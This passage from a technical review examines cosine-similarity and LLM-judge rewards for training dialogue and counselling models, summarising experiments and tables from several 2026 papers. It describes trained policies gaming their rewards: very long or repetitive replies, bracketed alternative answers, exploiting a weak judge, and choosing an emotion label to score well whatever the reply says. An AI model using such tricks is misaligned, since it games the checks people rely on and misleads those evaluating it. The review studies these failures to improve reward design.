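Averaging would be a problem even with a perfect encoder. A real encoder also has to compress a reply's topic, wording, tone and stance into one vector. If it mainly captures topic, it could give similar vectors to replies that a grieving owner would take very differently. "I'm sure it was your fault" and "I'm sure it wasn't your fault" have opposite meanings but differ only by a negation. "At least he was only a dog" and "He was so much more than a dog" are about the same loss but differ in tone. How similar the vectors are depends on the encoder, so a developer should test such pairs before using cosine similarity as a reward.

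Some measurements suggest that the cosine between the embeddings of two replies can be fairly high even when a model gets most of the content wrong. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write what a particular person would say in response to a news item, a blog post or a chatbot's answer. They compared each output with the person's real response using both this cosine and an LLM judge that looked for the same key points. On the chatbot conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model without this training scored about 2 out of 100 with the judge, but its average cosine was 0.38. Across six datasets, their trained model raised the judge's average score from 8.4 to 13.2, while the cosine rose only from 0.425 to 0.457.

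The judge was strict and deducted points for extra content, so its low scores don't mean the responses were nonsense. But if the judge is roughly right, much of the cosine similarity comes from a shared subject, and little of it depends on what the person meant.

Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan (2026) found a sharper mismatch in *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation*. They built a model that plays patients with substance use disorder so that new counsellors can practise. Each reply was supposed to convey a particular belief, coping strategy or other feature of the patient. They used BERTScore to compare the replies with ones written by GPT-5, and a smaller GPT-5 model to check whether the intended feature was present.

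| Model | BERTScore | Intended features at least partly conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.829 | 54.0% |
| MentaLLaMA, 7B | 0.856 | 47.1% |
| MentaLLaMA, 13B | 0.850 | 49.9% |
| MentaLLaMA, 13B, with an example | 0.850 | 52.7% |
| Naduvilakandy and colleagues' model | 0.844 | 56.8% |

The model with the highest BERTScore conveyed the intended features least often, and the two with the lowest BERTScores conveyed them most often. But the BERTScore differences are small, and the test used only 29 patient histories. The check for intended features also didn't penalise unnecessary material, so a longer reply had more chances to include the right feature. Cosine similarity between whole-text embeddings might rank the models differently.

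### Rewarding closeness to what people really said

The most direct evidence on training for closeness to human replies comes from experiments that measured closeness with LLM judges, so it applies to embedding rewards only by analogy. An LLM judge can detect a negation that an encoder misses, but length or politeness can also bias its scores in ways that may not affect cosine similarity. Both kinds of reward rest on the assumption that a good reply should resemble the one a person gave.

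In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested this assumption on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They cut each conversation at every turn, producing about 76,000 training examples, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the next turn. In one pair of experiments, the policy wrote 16 candidates and an LLM judge compared each with the real next turn. The judge gave each candidate two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity of meaning and one for how much of the real turn's information it included. GRPO trained the policy on the sum of the two scores. Only one of the two versions of the policy reasoned in writing before it replied.

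The other two experiments trained the model to assign a higher probability to the real next turn. One used SFT, and the other combined this objective with written reasoning.

Gandhi and colleagues then measured the average log-probability that each model gave to real replies it had not seen in training. Two annotators compared 100 continuations from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate one in each pair. If a model wrote as well as the people in the dataset, its continuations would be chosen about half the time.

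| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Similarity judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | No wins |
| Similarity judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | No wins |
| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real-reply probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with reasoning, while the real replies became less probable. If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as seems likely, the untrained model gave a typical token of a real reply a probability of about 2.8%. SFT raised this to 18%, and training on the judge with reasoning lowered it to 0.004%.

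The log-probabilities alone don't show that the judge-trained models wrote badly, because a policy could learn one excellent way of replying and give every other way a very low probability. It is also unsurprising that the models trained to raise these log-probabilities did best on them. The human comparison is much stronger evidence, because the annotators were free to prefer a reply that differed from the real one. They never preferred a reply from either judge-trained model, although they had chosen the untrained model's reply more than a third of the time.

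The printed examples and the list of faults show why. The policies learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details of the conversation, ask needless questions and repeat recent turns word for word. They also put several alternative replies in brackets, which is a crude version of the blend in the derivation. Because a policy isn't given the person's actual reply, it can raise its expected score by offering several. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler tricks and tried a reward based on length, but the policies learned other tricks.

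Part of the problem was the judge, which was the same 3-billion-parameter model that the team was training. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. The completeness score also encouraged longer replies. An embedding reward has no completeness score, and adding paragraphs would often make a reply less similar to a short reference. Repeating the other speaker's words might still raise the reward, because a reference reply on the same topic is likely to share some of them.

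Even when only one text can be right, a reward for recovering its content doesn't guarantee readable writing. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct a short text from another model's internal state, rewarding reconstructions that preserved the text's gist, details, names and numbers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the recovery score rose from 0.458 to 0.608, but the share of highly repetitive outputs also rose, from 0.6% to 28.4%. The task is far from dialogue, and the judge was again a language model.

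### Reasoning that makes the real reply more probable

The best-performing method in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments also uses real replies. It bases its reward on how probable the real reply becomes after the policy has reasoned about the conversation, not on how closely a generated reply resembles the real one.

Call the conversation x, the real reply y* and the reasoning z. The overall probability of the real reply is an average over all the reasoning the policy might write:

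p(y* | x) = average over z of p(y* | x, z)

Training on the logarithm of this average directly was unstable, so the team used a lower bound. The logarithm of an average is always at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a result called Jensen's inequality:

log p(y* | x) ≥ average over z of log p(y* | x, z)

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either of two pieces of reasoning, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The average probability is 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.39. The average of the two logarithms is −1.61. This second figure is a lower bound on the first, which is the true log-probability of the reply, so raising it raises the minimum value the true figure can take.

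Each training step makes the real reply more probable after each piece of reasoning, as SFT would. It also reinforces reasoning that made the real reply more probable than the other reasoning in the group did. In the example, it would reinforce the first piece and discourage the second. No judge scores the policy's own replies, so making them longer or more flattering doesn't increase the reward.

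This objective treats uncertainty differently from a similarity reward. Suppose the human reply is equally likely to offer comfort or advice, and nothing in the message indicates which. Reasoning that commits to comfort makes an advice reply very improbable, and the logarithm turns that low probability into a large penalty. The policy scores higher by leaving both possibilities open. If the message does contain a clue, reasoning that uses it gets a higher reward. The policy can then write a definite reply of either kind instead of blending the two.

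The win rates don't show that the added reasoning helps much. The model trained with reasoning leads the SFT model by 2.5 points, which chance could easily produce with two annotators and 100 samples. The printed examples favour the reasoning model, but one of them also shows a limit of using human conversation as the target. A speaker says their cat has run away and that they still hope she will return. The SFT model asks where she went, which the conversation has already covered. The reasoning model says it is sorry, then adds that it has a very cute cat too. A person might naturally say that, but a dialogue model shouldn't, because it has no cat.

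### Plausible replies without a match

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that matching a single response is the wrong aim, because the same person could say many different things in the same situation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate individual users, given each user's earlier messages and a summary of their habits. Their method, Turing-RL, rewards a generated message if a judge can't easily tell it from the user's real one.

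The judge, a much larger language model, sees the user's history, the real message and the policy's message. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the policy's does. The reward is:

R = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, which means the judge can't decide, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because a message that seems far more human than a real person's has probably exploited the judge, which they had seen in early experiments. The real message sets a standard of plausibility that the policy can meet with entirely different content.

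The researchers compared Turing-RL with a similarity reward, in which an LLM judge scored how well the policy's message captured the content of the real one. Both policies started from the same SFT model and used GRPO with a length penalty. In the final test, 360 participants saw a user's history and two candidate messages, and chose the one they thought the real user had written. The table shows how often participants chose the model's message, with 95% margins of error.

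| Training | Conversations with chatbots | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.49 ± 0.061 | 0.41 ± 0.045 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 ± 0.055 | 0.52 ± 0.049 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 ± 0.050 | 0.50 ± 0.051 |

On chatbot conversations, the similarity reward hardly changed the result of SFT, and Turing-RL did significantly better than the similarity reward (p = 0.022). On Reddit, both rewards improved on SFT, with no significant difference between them. The Reddit messages were harder to judge, and Wang and colleagues treat the human results as support for broad trends rather than conclusive evidence.

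Similarity rewards did much better in Wang and colleagues' experiments than in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. They did no visible harm on chat and seem to have helped considerably on Reddit. Differences in design probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues used a far stronger judge, penalised unsupported content and discouraged replies much longer or shorter than the real ones. Rewarding similarity therefore does not always cause the collapse that Gandhi and colleagues saw.

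But messages also didn't need to match the content of the real ones to sound human. According to a separate LLM judge, Turing-RL's messages were about as similar to the real ones as those of the policy trained for similarity. That similarity was very low, at 4.7% on chat for one version of Turing-RL, so people evidently found many messages plausible that covered almost none of what the user had said. Conversely, GPT-5 scored well for similarity on Reddit, probably because its long answers included more of the users' points, but its messages were easy to recognise as a machine's.

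Wang and colleagues also tested a version of Gandhi and colleagues' reward for making the real reply more probable. They dropped the part of the method that resembles SFT because training was more stable without it, so this was not a full test of the original. Their version did worse than the other two rewards in LLM evaluations, so they left it out of the human test.

Imitating a user convincingly is also a different goal from replying to one well. A real user might be curt, mistaken or rude, and an imitation should be too. Turing-RL shows that a reward can use a human reply without requiring a match, but a supportive dialogue model would need a judge that compares replies by how much they help, as in Echo-N1 and *PEER*.

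### Matching the emotion instead of the words

Wu and colleagues keep the real response as a target but change which parts of it the dialogue model has to match. They describe a response through six *latent states*: the person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating. For example, a user who thinks a policy is a bad idea could express that same stance bluntly or sarcastically, in different words.

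During training, the model sometimes writes a full response and sometimes only describes one state, such as empathy for the victims of a fire. An LLM judge compares a group of these descriptions with the real response and scores each from 0 to 1. GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring descriptions. When the model later writes a full response, it first reasons about the person's likely states.

Scoring states such as emotion and stance separately gives the policy clearer feedback. If one response gets the emotion right and the stance wrong, and another does the opposite, a single similarity score might be 0.5 for both, which wouldn't show what to fix in either. A cosine has the same problem because it combines every kind of resemblance in one number.

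The next table gives the judge's scores, out of 100, for how well the emotion in each model's responses matched the emotion in the real ones. The GRPO columns show models trained without and with reasoning, using overall similarity to the real response as the reward.

| Dataset | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with reasoning | HumanLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 8.8 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
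| Book reviews | 26.9 | 18.1 | 26.4 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Personal dilemmas | 21.8 | 14.3 | 20.8 | 27.1 | 29.1 |
| Political blogs | 14.8 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 16.9 |
| Chatbot conversations | 9.8 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Emails | 37.9 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 40.5 | 42.9 |

HumanLM had the highest score on four of the six datasets, but it led GRPO with reasoning by only about two points on those four and did worse on book reviews and chatbot conversations. A reward for overall similarity, combined with reasoning, brought the emotion of the model's responses closer to that of the real responses on every dataset, compared with the untrained model. This is modest evidence that a similarity reward can help a model match the emotion of the reference reply. It doesn't show that the reward would help a reply match the feelings of the person it addresses.

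SFT lowered emotion matching on four datasets, though it had produced natural replies in Gandhi and colleagues' study. Wu and colleagues say their SFT models copied people's tone well but wrote too much and often took the opposite side. It may be easier to plausibly continue DailyDialog's short everyday conversations than to guess a stranger's opinion on a family quarrel.

Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to respond to a Reddit post and then rate three simulated versions of their response. HumanLM's version was rated the most similar by 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9% for the model trained on overall similarity. HumanLM's lead over both was statistically significant. Rewarding overall similarity had therefore raised the LLM judge's scores, but the people being imitated did not find the responses more similar to their own.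 The participants knew best what they had meant, so their ratings are more convincing than an onlooker's. However, they were asked only about similarity, not whether the imitation would have been a better reply.

### Closeness in counselling systems

Counselling is more like the case of the bereaved dog owner, but the counselling systems that use embeddings in their rewards don't use them to compare a reply with one reference. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the standard similarity reward, though they show what else a closeness score can encourage.

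*Empathy-R1* compares the policy's answer with the person's question. It gives 1 point if the cosine similarity is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, plus up to 1 more for following a set format. The bad examples in its encoder's training data include answers with the wrong emotion and common generic sentences, so training moves the embeddings of both away from the question's. This should counteract the tendency towards vague replies, because the bad examples would include stock condolences, which would lie near the average of many references. Once an answer passes the threshold, the policy gains nothing by moving closer to the question.

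Twenty members of the public ranked six models' answers to 100 questions. On the project's own dataset, they ranked Empathy-R1's answer first 44.3% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the starting model. On an older dataset, they ranked it first 37.5% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The results are encouraging, but the ranking didn't include a version of Empathy-R1 without the cosine reward, so some of the preference may come from fine-tuning on 200 reviewed examples and from an instruction to analyse the person's emotions first.

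The word-overlap scores also don't show a simple link between closeness and quality. People preferred Empathy-R1's answers, which shared more individual words with counsellors' answers than the starting model's did. BLEU-1 rose from 0.253 to 0.314, but ROUGE-L fell from 0.117 to 0.045.

The model in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* was rewarded partly for similarity to the user's message, and it sometimes just paraphrased that message. When someone wrote that an ex kept texting and they didn't know how to respond, its reply was "So you're not sure how to respond?" A therapist might say this on purpose, but as a habit it would soon become irritating. The paper suggests that the relevance reward had too much weight.

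The model's emotion score calls for even more caution, because it measures an emotion label that the model writes after its reply. The score rose from 67% before training to 99% after reinforcement learning, but the model could earn the reward by choosing the right label, whatever the reply said. Most of the therapist's lines in the training data are labelled "neutral", and the paper acknowledges that the model came to favour that label. To someone who couldn't stop thinking about their dead grandmother, it replied, "And you wanna tell me what you wanna do for her?" The model labelled this reply neutral, as a therapist's lines often are, but the question would probably bewilder someone in grief. The model has only 124 million parameters, so the reward can't be the only cause of its clumsy wording.

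Naduvilakandy and colleagues' simulated patient shows more clearly how rewarding a model for staying close to a text can lead to copying. Their first reward measures how much of the model's attention (its internal weighting of earlier words) goes to the counsellor's question and the feature the patient should express, both of which are in the prompt. It uses neither embeddings nor word overlap. A second reward favours longer replies.

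When the team trained only on the reward for attention to the feature, the replies largely copied the feature's description (ROUGE-1 overlap of 0.53). With only the reward for attention to the question, the simulated patient repeated the counsellor's question (0.65). Over 94% of the replies in both runs were under 40 words. Training on all the rewards together reduced the overlaps to 0.06 and 0.09. But training on the length reward alone gave almost the same figures, 0.05 and 0.08, so that reward may have prevented the copying by giving short copied phrases a low score.

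### How to test the assumption

Researchers could study this question without training a policy. They could collect ten human replies to each of a few hundred messages from people in difficulty, then add three artificial replies to each set: a stock condolence, a blend of comfort and advice, and a cold rewrite of a good human reply. The people who sent the messages would rate all thirteen replies. The researchers would then compute the cosine similarity between each reply and every human reply in its set other than itself, also excluding the original when scoring its cold rewrite.

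If closeness is a sound measure, then among replies to the same message, those with higher cosines should also have higher ratings. Comparing across messages would be misleading, because some messages attract more uniform replies. If the stock condolence scores above most human replies on the cosine but not in the ratings, the pull towards the average is real and harmful. If the cold version has nearly the same cosines as its original, the encoder does not capture tone. The results would probably vary with the message, since people may largely agree on how to answer news of a death but not a complaint about a partner.

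A training experiment could then compare three ways of using the ten references. The reward could be a reply's cosine with one reference chosen at random, its average cosine with all ten, or the highest of the ten cosines. The first two have the same expected reward, so averaging would reduce the noise but still pull replies towards the middle of the references. *Empathy-R1* averages its overlap scores over all available human answers, which is fairer than relying on one answer but still favours replies that resemble the typical answer. Taking the highest cosine, much as Krishnan and Evans's prototype does, removes this pull. BLEU with several references, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments, is somewhere between averaging and taking the highest, since a reply can match phrases from different references.

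Taking the highest cosine also has a drawback: a single callous or mistaken reference would be enough to earn a similar reply the full reward, so someone would have to check the references or weight them by quality. The highest cosine also doesn't show which of several good replies suits a particular user, which RLVER tries to learn from simulated reactions. The experiment should therefore include some messages that make the sender's wishes clear and some that don't. On the clear messages, the references should mostly agree, and one may be enough. On the unclear ones, the policy trained on the highest cosine should produce a greater variety of definite replies, and the senders' ratings would show whether they prefer these to a blend.
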